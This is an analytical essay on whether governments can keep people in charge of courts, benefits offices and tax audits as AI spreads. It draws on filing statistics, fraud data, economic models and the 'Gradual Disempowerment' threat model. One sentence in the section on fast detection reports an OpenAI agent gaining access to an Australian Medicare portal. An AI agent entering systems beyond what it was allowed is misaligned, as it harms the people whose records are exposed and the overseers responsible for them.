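Suppose an office of 50 people clears 1,000 filings a week, spending about two hours of staff time on each. Applicants then start writing with AI, and 3,000 filings arrive every week. The office can respond in five ways:

| Response | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hire 100 more people | Each filing still gets two hours, but the payroll triples | A person |
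| Change nothing | 2,000 filings a week pile up, and after a year a new applicant faces a two-year wait | A person, eventually |
| Charge a fee or cap filings | Fewer filings arrive, including fewer good ones from people who can't pay | A person |
| Let software sort the filings | Staff work on the filings that the software ranks highest | A person, for the filings that staff reach |
| Let software decide | The office clears all 3,000 each week | AI |

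Only the last response openly delegates the decision, but sorting can come close to doing so. If staff never reach the 2,000 filings that the software ranks lowest, the software has in effect refused them. Software that groups filings with the same argument is safer, because an official can then deal with many together.

### Lawsuits written with chatbots

American federal courts have detailed records of such a flood. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases. The courts received about 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. Nearly all the growth came from people suing without a lawyer. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing the first complaint. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026),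 the count for 2026 had reached 29,323 by May. If that count began in October, when the courts' financial year starts, 2026 is on course to exceed 2025.

Each case also produces more paperwork. The average number of docket entries, such as motions and orders, in a case's first 180 days rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Combined with the nearly 80% rise in cases, that makes about two and a half times as many entries, close to the 158% increase per court that Shah and Levy measured by mid-2025. Yet the courts still close about the same share of these cases within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges may be working longer or reading less, but these figures don't show which. The courts can't add judges themselves, because only Congress can create the posts.

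It is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of the freely written complaints filed without a lawyer after ChatGPT's release, after allowing for false alarms. But the rise above the earlier average accounted for about 35% of such suits in that period. The difference may include people who used a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves, or something else may have driven part of the rise. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to growing consumer debt as a factor.

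The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the others, and they were no more likely to win. A court that discarded every complaint that looked AI-written would still lose the 39% of flagged complaints that survived dismissal. Flagged complaints were also more likely to come from people filing for the first time, so the surge in filings does not come only from a few habitual litigants.

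So far, judges have mostly rationed access to the courts. Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten suit had failed. Three months later he returned with a typed one and 50 additional filings, which he had produced with ChatGPT and Claude. Court staff had to read and record every one before the judge dismissed the case. The judge ordered that any more would be "shredded without any additional notice". The $405 fee for starting a federal case could not have prevented this, because it doesn't rise with the number of documents. Mach's *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (2026) reports that a judge on British Columbia's highest court also warned litigants about irrelevant AI filings in October 2026. Such a cap leaves the decision to a person, though it can also silence someone whose next filing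 would have had merit.

An agency that saves on staff by letting filings pile up can shift work to the courts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that suits filed without a lawyer in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, nearly all of them attempts to force the immigration agency to act. Vermont is not a typical example, since Shah and Levy attribute its increase to a particular group of immigrants who chose that court strategically.

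### Fraud, deepfakes and misleading investments

Fraudsters are more clearly opponents than litigants are, and many work from abroad. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of colleagues. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, 17% more than the year before. AI featured in 22,364 of them, and these accounted for nearly $893 million of the almost $21 billion in total losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

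AI therefore accounts for about 2% of recorded complaints and 4% of losses. These shares are probably too low, because a victim may not realise that a voice or message was artificial. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said its figures could be understated. The shares also can't be compared with earlier years, because this was the first time the FBI reported AI separately. Online crime was growing long before chatbots. The FBI says complaints have risen from a few thousand a month in its reporting centre's early days to a few thousand a day.

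INTERPOL estimates that worldwide fraud losses reached $442 billion in 2025, according to Zawya. INTERPOL (2026) says AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable and that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns. The profitability figure is hard to judge because the comparison requires knowing which frauds used AI. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* presents it as something investigators believe. The article also reports that sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, has increased in every region over the past two years. Criminals can now make such images from ordinary photographs, so people who never took a sexual image can become victims.

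Some of the most successful police responses don't require AI to make any decisions. Since 2024, the FBI has looked for people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and warned them. HSToday reports that the operation has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 per person. The total depends on an estimate of what victims would otherwise have paid. Another operation, across 16 African countries, led to 651 arrests between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Help Net Security.

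Police need foreign help to make such arrests. Governments have been trying to strengthen this cooperation, including at a March 2026 fraud summit in Vienna, which the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* describes. But countries can cooperate against crime without agreeing on how much work their own offices give to AI. An agreement that limited governments' use of AI wouldn't stop fraudsters from using it. Rules that kept criminals from getting powerful models might help more, if countries could enforce them.

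Financial supervisors also face more material than their staff can read. Firms changed or withdrew almost 20,000 promotions in 2024 after Britain's Financial Conduct Authority intervened, up from about 10,000 in 2023 and fewer than 600 in 2021. The authority attributed an earlier jump partly to better digital tools. These figures measure the authority's activity, not the money consumers kept, and they don't separate AI-written promotions from others. In the United States, FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, uses software to search hundreds of billions of orders, quotes and trades a day for signs of manipulation. No staff could read them all, but investigators can spend months examining a suspicious pattern after the software finds it.

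### Tax audits with fewer auditors

There is little evidence that the American tax agency, the IRS, uses AI because its opponents do. Underpayment was already a large problem before ChatGPT existed. The IRS estimates that taxpayers failed to pay $688 billion on time for 2021, mostly because they underreported what they owed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the agency in June 2025, up from the 10 the agency reported in 2022. Part of the increase is due to late record-keeping, since 43 uses had begun before the 2022 list but were recorded only later. In most of the uses aimed at fraud and unpaid tax, software gives a risk score or recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue the case.

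*The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes how the IRS now uses a model to find individual tax returns worth examining, which employees used to do by hand. The model suggests three issues to examine in each return, though the examiner and her manager can add or remove issues. The IRS moved 14 employees who had classified returns to examination work and expects them to add about $26.1 million a year in tax assessments.

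That is almost $1.9 million per employee, far more than an examiner costs. If the estimate is roughly right, a tax office can pay for more people out of what they collect, which the office in the queue example can't do. Yet Money (2026) reports that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff and opened 205,000 audits in the 2025 financial year, down from 335,000 in 2024. The agency plans to use more AI and fewer human auditors. A different budget could reverse that choice, which the agency's opponents didn't impose.

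The benefit of the models is also uncertain. The inspector general found that the IRS couldn't readily show whether they worked better than its earlier methods. GAO reports that the agency may not use one model for choosing audits, because it may no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

### Fast detection and slower penalties

An agency must sometimes detect an attack as fast as its opponent acts. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If an automated intruder can copy records within seconds, a security officer who reads the alert an hour later cannot prevent it, so software must be able to block the connection. A mistaken block does fairly little harm, because a person can restore access the same day.

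Penalties are different because they rarely have to be immediate. Suppose a tax office receives a million refund claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent, and its software stops 95% of the fraudulent claims but also 2% of the honest ones. That is 9,500 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones, so about two thirds of the people affected have done nothing wrong. If the office fined all of them automatically, it would repeat the central failure of Robodebt. If it only held their refunds until an official had reviewed each claim, most of the harm to honest claimants would be the delay.

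An official who checks 20 of those claims per week, 50 weeks a year, can check 1,000, so the office needs about 29 officials. If each costs $100,000 a year and the average refund is $3,000, the checks cost $2.9 million and the office avoids paying out $28.5 million in fraudulent refunds. Having people make the final decision therefore costs about a tenth of what the software saves. The checks would cost more relative to the savings if payments were very small, or if fraudsters sent so many convincing claims that the software could no longer tell most of them from genuine ones.

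A government can also slow its opponents down. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours when they have good reason to suspect fraud. Fraudsters can still write a thousand messages a minute, but the bank has time to call the customer before the money leaves. Honest customers occasionally have their payments delayed too. Periodic auctions similarly reduce the advantage of speed on an exchange, but a country can impose payment delays on its own banks without driving away much legitimate business.

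### The cases that officials never see

If software chooses the cases, officials lose part of the decision, even if they make every final ruling. An examiner can clear a taxpayer whom the software wrongly selected, but she can't pursue one whose return never reaches her. Her review therefore protects people from false accusations better than it protects the public from missed offences. If the software overlooks a new kind of evasion, nobody may notice, because all the audits concern other things.

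This loss is not entirely new. The IRS scored tax returns with a formula before it had its newer models, and an office that can examine only a small share of returns has to choose somehow. Human classifiers can also miss a new scheme, but 14 of them may not all miss the same ones, whereas a single model will tend to miss the same schemes in every return it scores.

Managers still decide what the software should look for, and this can matter more than any single audit. In a pilot, another IRS model brought in more tax per hour of examination but also led to more audits that found nothing to change. The inspector general found that IRS management had not decided whether to deploy it. That decision depends on how much inconvenience to honest taxpayers the extra revenue is worth, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

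An agency can regain some control by choosing some of its cases at random. Suppose it carries out 5,000 audits a year and picks 250 of them by lottery. If 2% of all taxpayers use a scheme that the software misses, the lottery should turn up about five of them, enough to alert an attentive examiner. The IRS has a research programme that examines returns to measure compliance across groups of taxpayers. The inspector general also suggested comparing the issues that the IRS's model recommends with those that examiners pursue, to see where the two differ.

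Random audits usually recover less money than targeted ones and burden more honest people, so they are easy to cut when staff are scarce. Cutting audits of any kind also leaves an agency with fewer results to learn from. IRS officials told GAO that, with fewer audits, they may not have enough data to train new models or update old ones when tax law changes.

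## Whether a democracy can keep a brake without international agreement

Tight budgets, staff shortages, foreign chatbots and fraudsters who use AI all push public offices towards AI, but a government still has some way to keep people in charge under each of these pressures. Doing so for decades is harder, because a brake on delegation has to survive elections, cheaper technology and opposition from companies.

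### Who bears the harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents caused by careless use of AI mostly harm the country that allows them, so countries have no straightforward reason to race each other towards lax rules. The essay describes a tool from the American software company Epic for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. It missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly detected infections doctors had already noticed. The patients it failed were in the hospitals that used it, just as the people Robodebt harmed were Australians.

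Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with nuclear technology. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants. Accidents at the plants threatened people living nearby, and in many countries those people turned against nuclear power. The comparison leaves out military AI and attacks on other countries. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a government in a great-power conflict might tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but they saw no sign of this in how countries were adopting AI.

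This argument is about AI that fails, but AI that works is a greater temptation. If a foreign factory cuts its costs with reliable software, its competitors lose orders even though it has no accidents. *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* (Rodrik, 2020) draws a broader distinction. A "beggar-thy-neighbour" policy benefits a country only by harming others and leaves the world worse off, as when a large country uses a tariff to make foreign suppliers lower their prices. A "beggar-thyself" policy mainly harms the country that adopts it. Rodrik sees a strong case for international rules against beggar-thy-neighbour policies but a very weak one for rules against beggar-thyself policies, since a government that harms its own country already has a reason to stop.

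Rodrik's model also helps to distinguish exposed from sheltered domains. If a is how far a country takes a policy and b is how far its rival does, the country's welfare is:

welfare = w(a) + T(a − b)

Here w is the effect of a country's policy at home, and T is what the country takes from its rival by going further. Suppose the policy is delegation to AI, w is −(a − 4)² and T is 2(a − b), where a is the country's level of delegation and b is the rival's. Without a rival, the country would choose 4. With one, it chooses 5, because moving from 4 to 5 gains 2 from the rival and loses only 1 at home. The rival does the same, the gains cancel out, and each country ends up 1 worse off than if both had stopped at 4, so an agreement to stop there would help them both. For delegation in family courts, T is zero, so the country's best choice is 4 whatever the rival does.

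Even when T is zero, the choice can be hard, because voters may disagree about w. Not every loss to a foreign competitor comes from a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. A car maker that becomes more efficient takes customers from foreign rivals but also sells cheaper cars. Rodrik finds only a few clear economic examples of beggar-thy-neighbour policies, including cartels and tax havens that attract paper profits without real investment. On this view, international rules are more useful against tax havens than for deciding who staffs a benefits office.

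### Fuel pumps and reactors

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own fuel since 1949. Drivers can freely cross into neighbouring states, all of which allow self-service. Yet the ban has survived more than 75 years of elections, and in a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll 73% of residents said they preferred to have someone else fill their tank.

Having an attendant pump gas costs little. If an attendant costs $20 an hour and serves 15 cars an hour that take 12 gallons each, the service adds about 11 cents per gallon, or less than 4% to a price of $3. The added cost also stays low, because no self-service pump can save more than the attendant's wage.

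Oregon introduced a similar ban in 1951 and gave it up in stages. It first let drivers in thinly populated counties fill their own tanks, and it suspended the rule during emergencies such as heatwaves. In 2023 it allowed self-service throughout the state, though stations in larger counties must still have attendants for at least half their pumps. Supporters said stations could not find enough staff. No foreign competitor was involved, and each exception let more drivers find out that they could manage without help.

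Nuclear power is a more demanding test, because electricity affects the whole economy. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. It never opened, and in 1999 parliament put the ban on nuclear power into constitutional law. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and in 2011 voters rejected a return to nuclear power. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%.

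These decisions needed no treaty, but some governments delayed or reversed them when energy became scarce. Germany kept its last three reactors open for a few extra months after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, then closed them in April 2023. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Nuclear power was also never much cheaper than coal or gas. If it had supplied electricity at a tenth of the price, as some of its early promoters hoped, so many countries would probably not have gone without it.

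### One list for courts and companies

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists "high-risk" uses of AI. Systems with these uses must meet extra requirements, including that people can oversee them. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the list includes software for hiring and managing staff, checking borrowers' credit and pricing some kinds of insurance, as well as software for schools, police forces, border authorities and courts. The same law therefore covers an exporter's personnel department and a criminal court, although only the exporter has foreign rivals.

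The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the change took effect six days before the deadline (TechTarget, *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, 2026). The requirements will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in products such as medical devices and toys from August 2028.

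Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay was surrounded by talk of protecting Europe's competitiveness. That reasoning has some force for hiring software, because a European manufacturer has to pay for compliance while its competitors abroad do not. It has none for courts, because they don't lose cases to foreign courts by waiting for safer software. The delay also covered courts because they were on the same list as hiring software.

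However, the Legal 500 reports that the preamble to the new law cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, rather than competitiveness, as the official reasons. A lawyer quoted by TechTarget explains that the Act defines outcomes in broad terms and relies on technical standards to specify how organisations should achieve them. Without the standards, a company could try to comply and still not know whether it had succeeded. New Jersey's rule that attendants must pump fuel avoids this problem because anyone can see whether a station is following it.

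The delay was not a general retreat from regulation either. The same law bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent and gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers to investigate companies, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had wanted to scrap employers' duty to ensure staff understand the AI they use, but legislators kept a weaker version, which Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes as a duty to take measures that support this understanding. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, considers the changes more cosmetic than real.

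The EU case is therefore weak evidence that competition forces governments to give up their brakes, but good evidence that when one law covers many domains, a delay in one can delay the rest. Germany could apply its older limits on fully automated decisions in public offices without waiting for the AI Act's standards. A government that wants to keep arguments about exports from affecting its rules on AI in courts can put those rules in a separate law.

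### When AI costs a tenth as much

A brake that costs little today may cost far more later. If a human service costs 100 and AI can provide it for 80, the human version costs 25% more. If the AI version's cost later falls to 10, the human version will cost ten times as much.

The ratio exaggerates the burden on the country, though. The table assumes that the service takes up 2% of national income:

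| Cost with AI | Cost with people, relative to AI | Saving given up | Share of national income given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.25 times | 20 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 2 times | 50 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10 times | 90 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 100 times | 99 | 1.98% |

The ratio of human to AI costs can grow without limit, but switching to AI cannot save more than the service costs now. If a country can afford human judges today, cheaper software will not change that. Savings add up across services, however. If a country keeps people in services worth 20% of its income, AI at a tenth of the cost would save it 18% of its income, and voters would notice. The cost disease can also make human services more expensive over time, which would increase the possible saving.

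Letting AI draft decisions makes it less expensive to have a person make them. In the earlier example of a benefits claim, AI drafting cut an official's time from 60 minutes to 25, which lowers the labour cost from 100 to about 42. AI deciding alone costs 10, so having a person make the decision costs the country an extra 32 instead of 90.

Quality is a harder problem than cost because the ceiling does not apply to it. Suppose human doctors miss 10 of every 100 tumours on a scan and software misses two. A rule against using the software would delay the diagnosis of eight tumours in every 100, and few voters would support it for long. They might still want a doctor to decide on the treatment, but the doctor would have to use the software's reading.

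Voters may choose to remove a brake on automation even where they could keep it. Roy and Saha, in *Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace*, model an election in which two parties compete on how much they would limit automation and how they would share its gains. If automation is productive enough, both parties promise as much automation as possible. Every worker then risks losing her job, but all the gains go to the working population, and most workers can expect to earn more than their old wage.

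Voters might accept the risk because they gain on average. Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a 40% chance of losing her job. If her share of the gains is 50 whether or not she keeps it, her expected income is 60 + 50, or 110, so a party that offers her this deal can beat one that protects her job. By the test set out at the start, voters in this model give up the brake by choice, in exchange for a share of the gains. The result also depends on the party keeping its promise to share the gains after the workers have lost their jobs. And the voters in the model care about income, while people may want a human judge for reasons unrelated to their wages.

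### Investments that change the vote

Companies can also change what voters want without lobbying or persuading anyone. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) calls this the "political hold-up problem", which arises because a company's investment in a technology is irreversible, while a majority can always change the law later.

In their model, a firm chooses between technologies that differ in what they cost with and without a regulation. The voters, who are also potential customers, then decide by simple majority whether to regulate. Suppose a robotaxi company expects a rule that requires human operators to supervise its cars remotely. Each voter values the rule at 2 per week and takes one ride a week, and fares rise and fall with the company's costs. The company can build either of two systems:

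| | Cost per ride without the rule | Cost per ride with the rule | Effect of the rule on fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, easy to supervise | 8.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |
| System B, hard to supervise | 8.5 | 12.0 | +3.5 |

Passengers vote for the supervision rule if the company builds A, because the rule is worth 2 to them and adds only 1 to the fare. They vote against it if the company builds B, because it would then add 3.5. B is the worse system, but building it lets the company run without supervision at a cost of 8.5, instead of with supervision at 9. Passengers then pay 0.5 less but lose a rule worth 2 to them.

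The company can succeed only if it can pass the cost of the rule on to its customers and those customers make up enough of the electorate. It also needs a profit margin large enough to let it choose a less efficient technology. Gratton and Lee conclude that a firm's power over regulation depends on the same things as its market power. The company can still succeed if the rule passes before it invests, because it can build B anyway and wait for voters to repeal the rule.

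The paper's main real-world example is Uber, which built up a large passenger base and then used it to oppose restrictions. "We weaponized our customers", its former head of public policy said later. But Uber left Denmark in 2017 after a new law required taxis to have meters and seat sensors, and returned only in 2025, in partnership with a licensed taxi company. When it left, it had about 300,000 Danish users in a country of 5.7 million people, which fits the theory's emphasis on market share. Austria's vote against the Zwentendorf plant fits less well, because the plant was already built and paid for. The paper's results come from a model, and in practice an investment evidently does not always decide the vote.

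Courts and benefits offices don't compete for market share, but automating them can be just as hard to undo as automating businesses that do. Suppose an office stops hiring clerks and uses software to do the work of those who leave. If 10% of the remaining clerks leave each year, about 35% are left after ten years. To restore human decisions, the office would have to find and train new clerks while still paying for the software. Voters may refuse to fund this even if they would have paid to keep the original staff.

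The EU's delay makes such situations more likely. According to The Legal 500, a high-risk system in use before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company therefore has a reason to install its hiring software before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities do not get this permanent exemption.

Gratton and Lee recommend rules that a simple majority cannot repeal, such as constitutional amendments and ratified treaties. Independent authorities help only if such rules protect their mandate. By this reasoning, a country could have reason to sign a treaty to keep human judges even if its courts faced no foreign competition, because the treaty would make it harder for a later parliament to give them up. A constitutional rule can have the same effect without a treaty. Germany's constitution has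 protected Sunday as a day of rest since 1919, and only a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament can remove that protection.

However, a rule that is hard to repeal can preserve a mistake. If software turned out to treat defendants more fairly than judges do, a constitutional ban would delay the improvement by years. It makes more sense to write a general right into the constitution, such as a hearing before a person who can overturn the result, than a list of tasks that software may not do.

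### Overruled from the capital

A higher level of government can remove a city's or state's brake. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. In the executive order, he presented a single national approach as necessary for winning a race against foreign adversaries.

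Here the federal government used international competition as an argument against state laws that put a brake on AI, though no foreign country had taken anything from those states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress has to pass a law that overrides it, or a court has to strike it down. States kept legislating, and several restricted AI therapy in 2026, as Illinois had in 2025.

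The order distinguished between private and public uses of AI. It called for a draft federal law that would override state rules but exempt the states' own purchase and use of AI, along with some other subjects such as child safety. Under that approach, a state could lose its power to regulate a therapy company's use of AI but still keep human staff in its benefits office. The distinction between exposed and sheltered domains would put the line in roughly the same place, although an AI therapist talking to patients in Illinois has little to do with foreign rivalry.

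For the country as a whole, an override of this kind is a domestic choice. If a national majority removes New York's restrictions on robotaxis, New Yorkers have been outvoted, and an agreement with China would not have protected them unless it covered robotaxis. National governments can also protect brakes. A federal rule requiring human review would stop states from dropping their own requirements to attract business.

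### What voters want

In a March 2026 poll, only 6% of American registered voters said that the use of AI was moving too slowly, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026). The article contrasts this with political leaders' eagerness, and mentions the British government's hope that AI will revive a weak economy.

Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting a person to make a particular decision, which older surveys address more specifically. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Americans opposed letting AI make the final decision on whom to hire, and 7% were in favour. In a 2025 Pew survey, about 70% accepted at least a small role for AI in detecting fraud in benefit claims. Many people apparently don't mind if software searches for suspicious cases, but want a person to make the final decision.

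Such preferences may not be firm. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, describes public opinion on AI as unsettled. It reports that many people fear for their jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about the overall effect, and answers vary with age and how the survey frames the question. It also argues that heavy fixed investment gives the AI industry more to gain from influencing its regulators.

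*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. The paper describes a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and its subtitle states that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. When most voters show little interest, groups with a direct stake have more influence. Taxi drivers organised and kept robotaxis out of New York City, while people who may one day claim a disability benefit have no comparable organisation. A brake can therefore disappear because few voters notice, even if most would rather keep it.

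### What a lasting brake needs

California's rule on dismissals should be an easy brake to keep. In September 2026, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill on AI in the workplace, the state banned employers from firing people on the decision of AI alone. California's software companies and film studios compete worldwide, but the rule should add little to their costs because companies rarely fire people. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees and a payroll of $100 million fires 50 people a year, and a manager spends four hours on each case at $100 an hour. The rule costs the firm $20,000 a year, or 0.02% of its payroll, which is too little to lose it any foreign customers.

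The rule would be much harder to keep if it required people to do all the work that leads up to a dismissal, such as tracking performance and scheduling shifts. A democracy can therefore keep a brake on final decisions even in an exposed industry, if those decisions are rare and can wait a few hours. It can keep a brake on routine work in a sheltered domain, but voters have to pay for it each year, and the cost rises as AI improves.

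Keeping human decisions also requires a funder able to pay for them. If a parliament orders an office to keep human decisions and then cuts its staff by a third, the office can comply only formally, because the remaining staff have too little time for each case. The law could instead set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload, as Japan sets a minimum number of carers per resident. Managers could then not save money by shortening reviews, and parliament would have to change the rule publicly to get that saving.

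Finally, a country has to be able to return to human decisions if it changes its mind. An office that handles a randomly chosen tenth of its cases entirely without AI keeps some staff who know how to do the work and can train others. If the office's staff would cost 10 million a year without AI and half that with it, deciding a tenth of the cases by hand costs an extra 500,000 a year. The office can also compare the two sets of decisions, so voters would know whether the human decisions were worth the extra money.

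## How much human control the sheltered domains preserve

Suppose a country keeps people in charge of its sheltered domains for decades, while AI runs most of its industry and army. A citizen could still put her case to a person. But citizens' influence over the country as a whole would depend on what the people in charge could refuse to do, where the state got its money, and how much of each decision officials made themselves.

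### Officials who can refuse

A government needs many people to carry out its orders, and any of them can refuse an order, delay it or apply it leniently. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this gives people influence even under an autocrat. The autocrat still needs human police and soldiers, and so can't do too much harm to the groups those police and soldiers come from. AI that works as its owner intends would not object to an order on grounds of conscience.

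South Korea came close to needing this protection in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out, but that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Lawmakers voted against martial law within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. Limits on AI in courts and offices would cover the judges, who worked in a sheltered domain, but not the soldiers, who worked in an exposed one.

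Officials don't always refuse when they should, as when Australian public servants went along with Robodebt for years. Officials can also refuse when they should obey. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky denied marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour.

Refusal is also less effective if the government can easily replace the people who refuse. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and it took years to rebuild the workforce. The dismissals would have been much less disruptive if software had been ready to do the job. A country whose law keeps clerks in jobs that software could do is always in that position. If a simple majority can repeal the law, a government with a majority can threaten to replace officials who resist. A constitutional rule would make their refusal more effective.

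### Nearly half of the American economy

Sheltered domains are large. In May 2026 Tyler Cowen estimated that 40% to 50% of American GDP, made up of government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, will be "very slow to adjust" to AI (Lichtenberg, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, 2026). Because of this slowness, he expects AI to raise annual American growth by only half a percentage point, from 2% to 2.5%. Cost disease also tends to increase these sectors' share of the economy.

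Cowen's figure is rough and comes from a conference speech. His sectors only partly match the sheltered domains, because government includes the armed forces, which cost about 3% of GDP, and universities compete for foreign students. Cowen also predicts that these institutions will adopt AI late, which is different from deciding to keep people in charge.

A sector's share of GDP is a poor measure of its influence. Hospitals account for far more spending than a constitutional court but have far less influence over a country's direction. If the sheltered sectors' share grows only because human labour has become relatively expensive, citizens gain no extra control.

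Cowen makes a better argument for the influence of sheltered institutions in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), where he says that human bottlenecks become more important as AI becomes more productive. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number that reach patients depends on how fast the regulator approves them. The officials who approve drugs then have more influence over medicine, but the companies waiting for approval also have more to gain from replacing those officials with software.

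### A state that lives on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep their influence over the state after losing it in the economy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does most of the work, so companies pay little in wages.
2. The state gets most of its revenue from AI companies' profits, and citizens live on payments from the state.
3. The state no longer needs citizens to be productive, so it loses less by ignoring them.
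4. The companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which increases their wealth further.

The second step is meant to help people, but it makes them depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Regulation may not prevent the fourth step, because those being regulated can also influence their regulators. Governments regulate tobacco, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades shaping laws and public attitudes.

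*Gradual Disempowerment* compares this future with "rentier states", which get their money from sources such as oil instead of taxes. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Kuwait fits this description well. It has no personal income tax, and most Kuwaiti citizens with jobs work for the state. Yet in May 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. A country can evidently have a large human bureaucracy and still give its citizens little control, because rulers can use government jobs to buy support.

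Norway fits much less well. It had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one, although its oil fund now pays for more than a fifth of government spending. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports were less democratic, but ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Oil may do more to keep autocrats in power than to destroy established democracies. If so, a democracy with independent courts has less to fear than the comparison suggests.

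But AI could weaken citizens' influence more than oil has. Norwegians still work, and most of their government's revenue depends on that work. If AI replaced most wages, this would no longer be true even in Norway. A consumption tax would not fully solve the problem. If a household received 30,000 a year from the government and paid 8,000 back in consumption tax, the government would only be collecting its own money. It would depend on citizens again if they had income of their own, such as from shares in AI companies. A public fund could pay for human officials, but it would not make the government need its citizens in that way.

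### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Human officials also preserve little control if they approve whatever the software recommends. Experiments differ widely on how often people do this.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and let them consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give some confident wrong answers. In one experiment, participants who consulted it followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

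Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong, and officials review them the way these participants did. They would reject about 100 of the wrong recommendations but also about 690 of the right ones. If each rejection of a right recommendation led to a wrong decision, the office would make almost 1,100 mistakes, more than twice as many as the software alone. Frequent overruling therefore helps only if reviewers are much more likely to reject bad advice than good advice.

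Professionals can also fail to discount biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, reports a much higher rate of agreement with biased advice.

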